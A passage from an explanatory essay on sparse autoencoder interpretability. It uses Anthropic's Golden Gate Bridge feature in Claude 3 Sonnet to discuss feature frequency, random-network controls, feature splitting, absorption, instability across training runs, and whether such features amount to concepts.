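To find out why some concepts lacked features, the researchers looked at 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with single-word names that have few other common meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. The count is imperfect because it includes, for example, the verb "lead" with the metal. But in all four categories, common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually did not.

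The number of live features, meaning those that weren't dead, determined how common a concept had to be before it was likely to have its own feature. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by that number. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live features, the results for all three dictionaries fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve.

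For the largest dictionary, with its 12 million live features, the threshold is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. As an illustration, suppose that the Golden Gate Bridge comes up once in a million tokens and that a footbridge in a small town comes up once in a billion. Multiplying these frequencies by the number of live features gives:

| | 1.0 million live features | 2.7 million | 12 million |
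|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1.0 | 2.7 | 12 |
| Footbridge | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

A result slightly below 1 means an even chance. The famous bridge is near that threshold in the smallest dictionary and well above it in the largest, while the footbridge is far below it in all three. A dictionary would need nearly a billion live features to give the footbridge an even chance, about 80 times as many as the largest one had. If the share of dead features stayed the same, that would mean almost three billion features in total.

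The loss helps to explain this. In the earlier toy example, the loss on a token about birds is 16 when every feature is inactive and 3.75 when birds have their own feature. The SAE gets a similar reduction each time a concept with its own feature appears, so a feature for the famous bridge would reduce the total loss over the training text by 1,000 times as much as one for the footbridge. If there isn't room for both, training will favour the famous bridge.

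Another possible explanation is that the model itself represents rare things less distinctly. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations because the SAE's training text was so similar to the model's. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that rarity in the SAE's data is enough to make it miss a feature. In the paper's harder artificial setting, the researchers put in features that ranged in frequency from about one in 16 samples to one in 300,000 but were otherwise generated in the same way. Three types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of them, and even the best type found almost only the most frequent.

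A missing feature therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. The boroughs are the clearest case, because the model could answer questions about places for which the researchers had found no feature. A model may also identify one thing through several broader features. In Templeton and colleagues' example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. The researchers also inspected only the five most active features on one token, so they may have overlooked features that the dictionary contained.

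The same caution applies to comparisons with human categories. People consider robins more typical birds than cassowaries, but they also write far more about robins. If a dictionary has a feature for robins but none for cassowaries, frequency alone could explain the difference. To rule this out, researchers need to compare birds that appear equally often in text.

### Features from untrained networks

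If an SAE found similar features in a network that had learned nothing, the features could hardly be evidence of learned concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia, a family of open language models. The models they used had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of each model:

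- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a version with every parameter replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- a version with random parameters but the trained model's embeddings
- a control that used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice

The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, basing each description on examples of text that activated the feature. It then judged, from the description alone, whether the tokens marked in further examples were the ones that activate the feature. A feature counts as interpretable if these judgements are accurate.

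In the largest model, the features from the trained and random versions scored about equally well. Only the control scored near chance. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text didn't change the result. A high average interpretability score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

The interpretable features in a random network may come from structure in its input, which the network's layers don't necessarily destroy. Except in the control, a given token always starts with the same embedding, even if that embedding is random. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂, then multiplying it by a table of random weights W gives Wx = α₁(Wφ₁) + α₂(Wφ₂), which is still a sum of a few directions with the same strengths. Real layers also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found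 that random networks could preserve this structure and perhaps even sharpen it.

The scores do not show whether a feature represents a category of things. One feature from a random network responded to "Christian" both in "Hans Christian Anderson" (as the text spelled it) and in "Christian leaders". Another responded to "Stark" both in Starkville, a town in Mississippi, and in the name of the film character Tony Stark. An untrained model had a feature for "trainers" that covered gym staff, training equipment and running shoes. These features are easy to describe, but they only detect pieces of words.

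Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would reveal this difference. They calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on one kind of token. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Only trained models had many features that were both spread over different tokens and easy to describe. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, but it distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which the interpretability score does not.

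Other results also limit what can be concluded from the random-network control. An earlier Anthropic study of one-layer models found a clear difference in interpretability between trained and random networks, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. In a study of chess, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues object to using average scores as proof that SAEs find learned structure in trained models, but they do not claim that SAEs find none.

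The Golden Gate Bridge feature holds up fairly well against this control. A random network could easily yield a feature for the token "Bridge", but nothing in it would give the same direction to the bridge's names in English, Greek and Chinese, let alone to photographs of it. The model must have learned those connections. The control is a bigger problem for the millions of features that no one has examined as closely, because their interpretability scores may be weak evidence that they are more than token detectors.

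A related control keeps the trained model but limits what the SAE can learn. In experiments on real models, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* fixed either the encoder or the feature directions at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when a few features had to detect known concepts. On a test of changing one fact about a thing without changing others, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

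The numbers for the version in which directions could move are less damaging than they look. The researchers required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A direction can meet that requirement and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its start. That is far higher than the similarity between two random directions, so these SAEs could still learn a lot. The versions with fixed parts are a cleaner test, and their scores also suggest that standard evaluations are too easy to pass.

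### When probes do better

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons from 2025 in which SAE features were not good at detecting concepts, although one might expect them to be if they are the model's concepts. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one classifier on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B and another on the SAE features of the same activations. The classifier that used SAE features did no better, even when examples were few, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong.

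Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts and the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Four other methods detected the concepts better than SAE features did, including an ordinary probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present. SAEs also did worse at steering. Telling a model to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge when someone asks where to go today worked better than strengthening a feature. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

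Probes do better partly because SAE features are calculated from the activation, so they can't contain more information about a concept than it does, and they usually contain less. A probe trained on the activation can also use whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. A probe's advantage therefore shows that the SAE feature captures only part of what the model represents about the concept, which fits the evidence from London's boroughs. It doesn't show that the feature is an illusion.

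Peng and colleagues argue that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong kind of task. Concept detection and steering start with a known concept. The researchers say SAEs are more useful for finding unknown concepts, such as those that predict whether people click on a headline, or those a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. A researcher can't find these with a probe without first listing candidate concepts. An SAE trained on US congressional speeches produced features for criticism of Congress for inaction, for postal reform, and for people named Katie or Kathryn, a concept a researcher probably wouldn't have listed.

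The argument about what SAEs are for is persuasive, but the contrast isn't absolute. Researchers can ask a language model to propose candidate concepts and then test each one, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs have been improving on known concepts too. They also count a familiar concept as "unknown" if the researcher didn't know it was the answer to the question. For example, researchers who already know the concept of surprise can use an SAE to discover that it predicts clicks.

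In this sense, some of Anthropic's other features were more of a discovery than the Golden Gate Bridge feature. When asked to forget a word, Claude 3 Sonnet once replied that it had, which it can't do on request. The researchers looked at the features active just before its answer and noticed one for internal conflict, which they say they might not have predicted. They could find the Golden Gate Bridge feature by typing the bridge's name, but they could not have known beforehand that the SAE would learn a feature for this one bridge, separate from those for bridges and landmarks.

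## Whether a feature is a unit of the model or of the method

Inferring a human-like concept from the Golden Gate Bridge feature assumes that the feature belongs to the model, meaning that Claude 3 Sonnet itself divides the world the way the SAE's dictionary does. But the model may represent the bridge in some other way, and the feature's boundaries may come from the SAE. Another SAE might then draw different boundaries in the same model.

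### Feature splitting

The smallest of Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries has a single feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two in its place, and the largest has eleven narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. The new features point in directions close to the old one and have related meanings. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier example from an Anthropic study, in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

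The researchers enlarged the dictionary without changing Claude 3 Sonnet, so the model did not acquire ten more San Francisco concepts. It might have one concept that the larger dictionaries split, or eleven that the smallest combines. It might also have both the broad concept and the narrow ones, as a person can have concepts of a city and of its districts.

The training loss can't settle this, because splitting a feature tends to lower the loss whether or not the model sorts things into groups. Suppose tokens about San Francisco's food have the activation (4, 1) and tokens about its trams have (4, −1). With a penalty weight of 1, as in the earlier examples, a single feature pointing along (1, 0) has a loss of 4.75 on each token. Two features that point at the two activations have a loss of 3.87. Now suppose there are no groups, and the tokens are spread evenly along the line between (4,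 −1) and (4, 1). The same two features still reduce the average loss, from 4.08 to about 3.86.

The largest dictionary can have the lowest loss without being the most faithful. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) repeats a point by Leo Gao of OpenAI that a big enough SAE could learn a separate feature for every piece of data. Its reconstructions would be excellent, but no feature would group two things together, so the dictionary would contain no categories.

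### Moving features between dictionaries and taking them apart

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be broken down further. They tested completeness with a technique they call stitching. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its features, so they could add the contribution of a large SAE's feature to a small SAE's output and measure the change in error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the small SAE lacked. If it rises, the small SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. In that case, the researchers replaced the feature's counterparts in the small SAE with it instead of adding it.

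They did this mainly with eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one tended to reduce the smaller one's error if the feature had no close counterpart there (a cosine similarity below 0.7). Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, and adding them all reduced the smallest SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. So a larger SAE doesn't only split the smaller one's features into more specific ones, but also adds features that the smaller one missed.

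Stitching also revealed features in the larger SAEs that each resembled several features in a smaller one. We would expect a feature that had split off from a broader one to resemble only that feature, so these look more like combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one learns nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours these combined features, just as it favoured a shared feature for birds and bridges when the two appeared together. The SAE can therefore learn "blue square" as a unit even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

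To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It learned to rebuild each of 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304 parts, using about four parts at a time. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein were:

- science and scientists
- famous people
- space and astronomy
- Germany
- electricity
- words that start with a capital E

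The researchers split a feature for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. To check that such parts made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2, which suggests that some features in large SAEs are combinations of features in smaller ones.

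Leask and colleagues didn't study Claude, but it's easy to imagine the same result for the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose that a meta-SAE gave

bridge feature = 0.50 × San Francisco + 0.40 × bridge + 0.37 × landmark + remainder

where the three parts are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other and to the remainder. On this analysis the bridge feature would not be a basic unit. The model might pick out the bridge by combining broader properties, and the SAE would have given the combination an entry of its own because that lowers the penalty.

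However, the three parts account for only 55% of the squared length of the feature's direction. I chose the weights to match the result for GPT-2, where the meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance.

The remaining 45% matters a great deal for an individual concept. The Bay Bridge is also a well-known bridge in San Francisco, so its first three terms could be nearly the same as the Golden Gate Bridge's, and whatever distinguishes the two would be in the remainder. Einstein's parts have the same problem, because all but the capital E fit Max Planck about as well.

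A decomposition also doesn't prove that the model assembles the concept from those parts. A meta-SAE will find shared parts in any set of directions that fall into clusters, and directions may cluster only because the model represents similar things in similar ways. Leask and colleagues' results are strong evidence that some SAE features can be broken down further, but weaker evidence about what the model does. They studied only two language models, with dictionaries much smaller than Anthropic's.

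### Absorption

The sparsity penalty also encourages absorption, in which a broad feature fails to activate in some cases where a narrower one takes its place. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which a feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion", which has its own feature.

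A small calculation shows why. Suppose that the model represents "starts with L" along (1, 0) at strength 2 and "lion" along (0, 1) at strength 4. The activation for "lion" is then (2, 4), and the activation for "lamp", ignoring everything but its first letter, is (2, 0). The SAE can learn a lion feature that leaves out the first letter or one that includes it:

| Lion feature | Active on "lamp" | Loss | Active on "lion" | Loss |
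|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the first letter | L feature | 1.75 | L feature and lion feature | 5.50 |
| Includes the first letter | L feature | 1.75 | Lion feature only | 4.22 |

Including the first letter never has a drawback, because "lion" always starts with L. The encoder only has to switch the L feature off for "lion", which it can do with the weights (1, −0.5) and a bias of −0.5. These give 1.5 for "lamp" and −0.5 for "lion", and ReLU changes the −0.5 to zero.

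In this example the model represents the first letter of both words in exactly the same way, and the exception exists only in the dictionary. Anyone who looked only at the L feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent "lion" as starting with L. A feature for landmarks could likewise fail to activate on the Golden Gate Bridge once a dictionary has a separate feature for the bridge. This doesn't seem to have happened completely in Claude's case, since a feature for landmarks was among the five most active on the bridge's name. But absorption makes it risky to infer a model's categories from what activates a feature, because the missing members may be the ones famous enough to have their own features.

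### Different runs, different features

If features belong to the model, two SAEs trained in the same way should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random initial weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other, once by encoder weights and once by direction, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. A feature counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold is fairly generous, since it allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart.

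Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted where it was active. Features from untrained networks can also be easy to describe, so this doesn't prove that Pythia has such a category, but it suggests that a single SAE misses sensible features that another would find.

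The type of SAE greatly affects how many features recur. Paulo and Belrose got their low figures with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. SAEs that use ReLU and a sparsity penalty, like Anthropic's, were more stable, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of their features recurred. Leask and colleagues found close counterparts for 94% of features when they compared SAEs of the same size. However, the overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and Anthropic's largest is about 250 times the size of the one for Llama. It's hard to say from these results whether a second dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would contain the same bridge feature.

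The critic who raised the objection from the median activation also made a rough comparison of Anthropic's dictionaries. Anthropic had listed 22 safety-related features from the smallest dictionary, and the critic found only 7 of them, in some form, among those listed from the largest. A commenter replied that Anthropic's list was not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that a search of the full dictionary would find at least some of the missing features. This reply seems right, because the count mostly reflects which features Anthropic chose to publish. It is therefore much weaker evidence of instability than the comparisons between complete dictionaries.

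### The shapes of concepts

An SAE's design also limits which concepts it can isolate. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, start from the region of activation space where a feature is active. A ReLU feature is active wherever e · x + b is above zero, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model represents temperature along a single line, with cold at 1, lukewarm at 2 and hot at 3. A ReLU feature on that line can respond to both lukewarm and hot, or to both cold and lukewarm, but no choice of weight and bias makes it respond to lukewarm alone.

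The researchers compared four designs:

| SAE design | When a feature is active | Concepts that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| JumpReLU | As for ReLU, but with a learned threshold | The same |
| TopK | When it is among the k strongest | Those that differ in angle and all need about the same number of features |
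| SpaDE, the researchers' own | When the activation is close enough to a stored point, compared with the others | Those that differ in distance |

In two-dimensional artificial data, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but no more than 0.5 for a cluster that a straight line could not separate. SpaDE reached 1 for both. Another test used five clusters, each with between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAEs explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so an SAE with a small k described only the clusters with few dimensions well.

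The researchers found similar differences in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech, and in a vision model. They conclude that an SAE partly determines which concepts an investigator can see. The theoretical argument is convincing, but the clearest results come from artificial data. All the tests also used categories that exclude one another, as "noun" and "verb" do in that grammar. SpaDE also has a bias, and it sometimes divided one cluster in two.

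A flat boundary seems to work well enough for the Golden Gate Bridge, since the feature's strong activations are nearly all on references to the bridge. But we can't tell from this success how many concepts of other shapes Anthropic's ReLU SAEs missed or split up.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts have other shapes. A manifold here is a curved line or surface with few dimensions inside the much larger activation space. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the days of the week lie around a loop, and that colours, ages and temperatures form curves or surfaces on which neighbouring points have similar meanings. These shapes affect what the model does. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens to that of the "Thursday" tokens, the probabilities of the model's answers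 also changed gradually.

An SAE can describe such a shape with a small group of features that together act as coordinates for the whole shape, or with features that each cover one patch of it. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping features that each responded to part of a shape. For calendar years, some features covered a decade, while others responded to the last digit.

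Many sets of directions can cover the same shape equally well, which could explain why SAEs learn different features from the same model. Suppose the model represents a concept as a circle in two dimensions. One SAE might learn the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and another might learn (−1, 0), (0.5, −0.87) and (0.5, 0.87). Either set can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly without negative strengths. If the activations are evenly distributed around the circle, both sets have the same average loss, so the random start of training determines which one an SAE learns. The highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's test would find no shared features, even though both SAEs reconstruct the same circle.

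On this account, the model has the same concept in every run, but no single feature corresponds to it, and the features that tile it change between runs. The one, two and eleven San Francisco features could likewise be coarser and finer tilings of one region, in which case it would be a mistake to ask which of them is the model's concept.

If so, researchers should look for groups of features. Bhalla and colleagues did this by measuring which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other, as neighbouring tiles may. Without using labels, they recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found another for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider the method unreliable, though, because the tiles overlap so much.

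It isn't clear how much of the instability can be explained by manifolds. The best examples involve things that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature or the days of the week. A feature for country names in Supreme Court citations doesn't look like part of a manifold of that kind. The Golden Gate Bridge is a single object, with no obvious series of intermediate cases between it and Alcatraz, so a single direction may represent the bridge better than it would a colour.

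### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, questions the strong feature hypothesis, which leads people to expect a definitive dictionary of features. The hypothesis combines two claims. The first, the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model represents all or nearly all of its features as directions. The second is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would be a complete description of the model. Smith accepts that many features are directions but thinks the combined claim is probably false.

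Part of Smith's case is that it's unclear what would count as a simple concept. He mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and "dog" as seemingly easy examples, but "dog" could be one concept or a compound of many breeds, and it's not obvious whether "greyhound" should be a separate feature or a variation on "dog". He doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts for a model to discover. A model may also have internal variables that correspond to nothing in its input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count, and someone who looked only at the texts that activated the counter would struggle to understand it.

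Smith's other main argument is that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. He borrows this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such representation "tacit". The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it searched many possible continuations. In a sense it knows that the move is better, but perhaps no part of it represents the reason. Similarly, a network might move knights correctly through a collection of habits, without a feature for the rule.

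Some London boroughs had no feature, which Templeton and colleagues took as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found. That follows only if the model needs a feature for each thing it knows. If some of its knowledge is tacit, a larger dictionary might never contain features for the missing boroughs, or might contain ones that the model doesn't use as units.

Smith's examples show that tacit knowledge is possible, but they don't show how much of it a language model has. AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that its designers built around a network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of that kind inside a language model. He suggested a more testable objection in a reply to a comment. If the strong hypothesis were true, SAEs that are large and well-tuned enough should converge on the same features, and he knew of no evidence that they did, even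 in toy models.

Two years later, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg reported some evidence of this kind in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set, which they call atoms. They prove that if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They illustrate this informally with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree alone, this person would also need the word "nosidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better.

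The condition about varied combinations matters because a "blue square" feature can replace separate features for blue and square if the two always occur in the same proportion, but not if their strengths vary independently. The theory therefore doesn't rule out the combinations that Leask and colleagues describe, but it implies they should be less of a problem when the data are varied and the researcher allows the right number of active features.

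The theory also predicts that a small SAE will learn the most common atoms and that larger ones will keep these and add rarer ones. The three researchers tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for a standard method that doesn't use sparsity. In some hierarchies of concepts, a broad feature deteriorated as the SAE grew, as splitting would predict, but recovered in a still larger SAE.

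These findings are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's if a core of common features recurs and the rarer ones depend more on chance. Among the Pythia features, the most frequently active ones tended to recur in every run and the rarest tended not to recur in any, although the pattern in between was less regular. But two SAEs can also match because they share a bias, so a match doesn't prove that the atoms exist in the model. Embedding models also serve a different purpose from models that write text, so the results may not carry over to Claude.

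If they carry over, a broad San Francisco feature should reappear in some dictionary with more than 34 million features, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature should persist there too. Training more and larger dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, from different random starts, would test both predictions, but only Anthropic has access to the model's activations.

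## When an internal feature counts as a concept

Even if the Golden Gate Bridge feature is a unit of Claude 3 Sonnet itself, it may not be a concept. Philosophers disagree about what a concept has to do, and the feature meets some of their requirements better than others. The answer also isn't a simple yes or no. Claude might have:

- no concept of the bridge, if the feature only accompanies text about it or makes certain words more likely
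- a concept unlike ours, if the model tracks the bridge and reasons about it but draws different inferences or makes different mistakes
- a concept like ours, if the inferences and mistakes largely match as well

Evidence that the model has some concept of the bridge would not show that the concept is like ours.

### One bridge under many descriptions

The philosopher Ruth Millikan uses the term "same-tracking" for the ability to track one thing under different descriptions. Beckmann and Queloz build their account of conceptual understanding on this ability. They argue that learning to predict text encourages same-tracking, because a model can then use what it has learned from one description to continue text that contains another.

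The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge in six languages and in photographs, which is good evidence of same-tracking. Beckmann and Queloz add that it responds to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", though the text examples in the original study all name the bridge. They also describe a feature for eyes, which is a clearer case. It responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes. A colon stands for eyes only when it is part of a face, so a detector for particular words or symbols could not do this.

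Beckmann and Queloz also consider the sceptical reply that any system predicting text efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with whatever the text is about. Smoke correlates with fire but isn't a concept of fire. Likewise, a feature that correlates with the bridge can be a concept of the bridge only if something in the model uses it.

### Information and use

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out four conditions that are jointly enough for an internal state to represent something. Applied to the bridge feature, they are:

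1. The feature carries information about the bridge.
2. The model can exploit this information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the bridge, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt.
4. The feature plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

By information Yetman means mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Let X be whether a token is about the bridge and Y whether the feature is active. H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. In the earlier invented example, where most of the tokens that activate the feature are unrelated to the bridge, H(X) is about 21 millionths of a bit and H(X|Y) is about 5 millionths, so knowing whether the feature is active removes more than three quarters of the uncertainty. A feature can therefore meet the first condition, which only requires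 the mutual information, H(X) − H(X|Y), to be above zero, even when most of the tokens that activate it are unrelated to the bridge.

The other conditions are harder to meet. Yetman compares a representation to a map of Toronto. Someone who navigates by the map exploits its information about the streets, but someone who mops up spilled milk with it does not. The map also carries information about the printer's ink, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody navigates by that information. Similarly, the bridge feature probably carries information about whether a text comes from a travel guide, but the feature would represent this only if the model used it to do something that depends on the kind of text.

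Beckmann and Queloz attribute a stronger requirement to Yetman and to a 2026 paper by Williams: the model must exploit the feature in a way that explains its success at a task. Yetman, however, requires only robust behaviour, which need not be successful. Someone who always reads a map the wrong way round will get lost every time, but still has a map. The difference matters for the bridge feature because the model gave a false answer in the feature's best-known demonstration.

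If the feature met all four conditions, it would be a representation. Yetman leaves open whether such representations are concepts, and whether they represent the world or only properties of text.

### Golden Gate Claude

Steering tests whether a feature has a causal effect on the model's output. Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation and asked Claude what its physical form was. Normally the model answered that it had none, because it was an artificial intelligence. With the feature fixed, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour, towers and cables.

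Anthropic then let the public talk to a steered version, "Golden Gate Claude", for 24 hours. When users asked how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It would answer a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

The researchers chose the feature's label by looking at texts that activated it, then steered the model on prompts that did not. The effect of steering matched the label, though it could have been unrelated. The replies also used facts about the bridge where they were relevant. If steering had only made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely, it would be hard to explain why the model mentioned the toll when asked about money.

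Beckmann and Queloz suggest that Claude misapplied a concept when it called itself the bridge. The other two replies make this reading doubtful, because neither recommending the toll nor telling a story about a car mistakes anything for the bridge. A simpler explanation for all three replies is that steering made the bridge the topic, and the model brought it into whatever it was asked about. When the question was about the model's own form, claiming to be the bridge was an easy way to do that. The model still needs to connect the bridge with tolls and fog to give these replies, so it could have a concept of the bridge even if the simpler explanation is right. But its claim to be the bridge is no better evidence of a concept than its advice about the toll.

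The strength of the intervention is a further problem. Suppose the feature at its maximum contributes 1 to the activation, and everything else contributes 3 at right angles to it. Transformers typically rescale an activation before the next layer uses it. If the rescaled activation has length 1, everything else has length 3/√(1 + 9), or 0.95. With the feature at ten times its maximum, this falls to 3/√(100 + 9), or 0.29. "Everything else" includes the information that the speaker is an AI, so Claude may have called itself a bridge partly because rescaling weakened that information before later layers used it.

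Related directions would also become unusually strong. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the bridge feature would get a reading three times as high as the bridge feature normally reaches. Some of the effect might therefore come from directions for San Francisco or for tourist attractions. Steering at this strength shows what the later layers can do with the bridge direction, but it gives little evidence of what they do with it when somebody mentions the bridge in passing.

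Some of Templeton and colleagues' features for computer code give better evidence of misapplication, with somewhat weaker steering. One is active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. The researchers fixed it at five times its maximum activation and showed Claude a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude gave the output as 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. It applied the wrong operation to the right numbers instead of talking about addition in general.

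Another feature responds to errors in code, such as misspelled variables and division by zero, but not to a misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers set the feature to three times its maximum, Claude produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, Claude ignored a real error and predicted what the code would have returned without it. Raising and lowering the feature had opposite effects, as expected if the model uses it to judge whether code will work.

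### Kobe Bryant and the capital of California

Researchers can avoid extreme values by ablating a feature, which means setting it to zero where it would normally be active. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To complete it, the model has to connect Bryant to Los Angeles, then to California, then to Sacramento. The researchers ablated each active feature and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", the capital of New York. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers.

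Ablation requires a separate run of the model for every feature at every token, so the researchers often estimated the effects first:

attribution of feature i = fᵢ × (g · dᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the feature's strength, dᵢ is its direction, as before, and g is the rate at which the preference for "Sacramento" changes with each number in the activation. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the feature's strength, which is only roughly true. In the case studies, the estimate had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effect.

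On this prompt, only three of the ten most strongly active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The Lakers and California features mattered even though they ranked 70th and 97th by activation strength. This is another reason to be cautious about ignoring weak activations, although a feature can be weak compared with others and still be near the top of its own range.

The researchers then asked the model about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, expecting the answer Boston. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalry and competition. Ablating the California and Los Angeles features now made little difference. This is consistent with the model using the California feature for questions that depend on the state. The result comes much closer to meeting Yetman's second condition than Golden Gate Claude does.

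Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they compared "Sacramento" with other words, the method sometimes picked out features for trivia questions or geography in general. On some other prompts, it mainly found features that reflected the model's input or output, with no interesting steps in between. They also measured how strongly the model preferred one answer to another, and removing a feature can weaken that preference without changing the model's answer.

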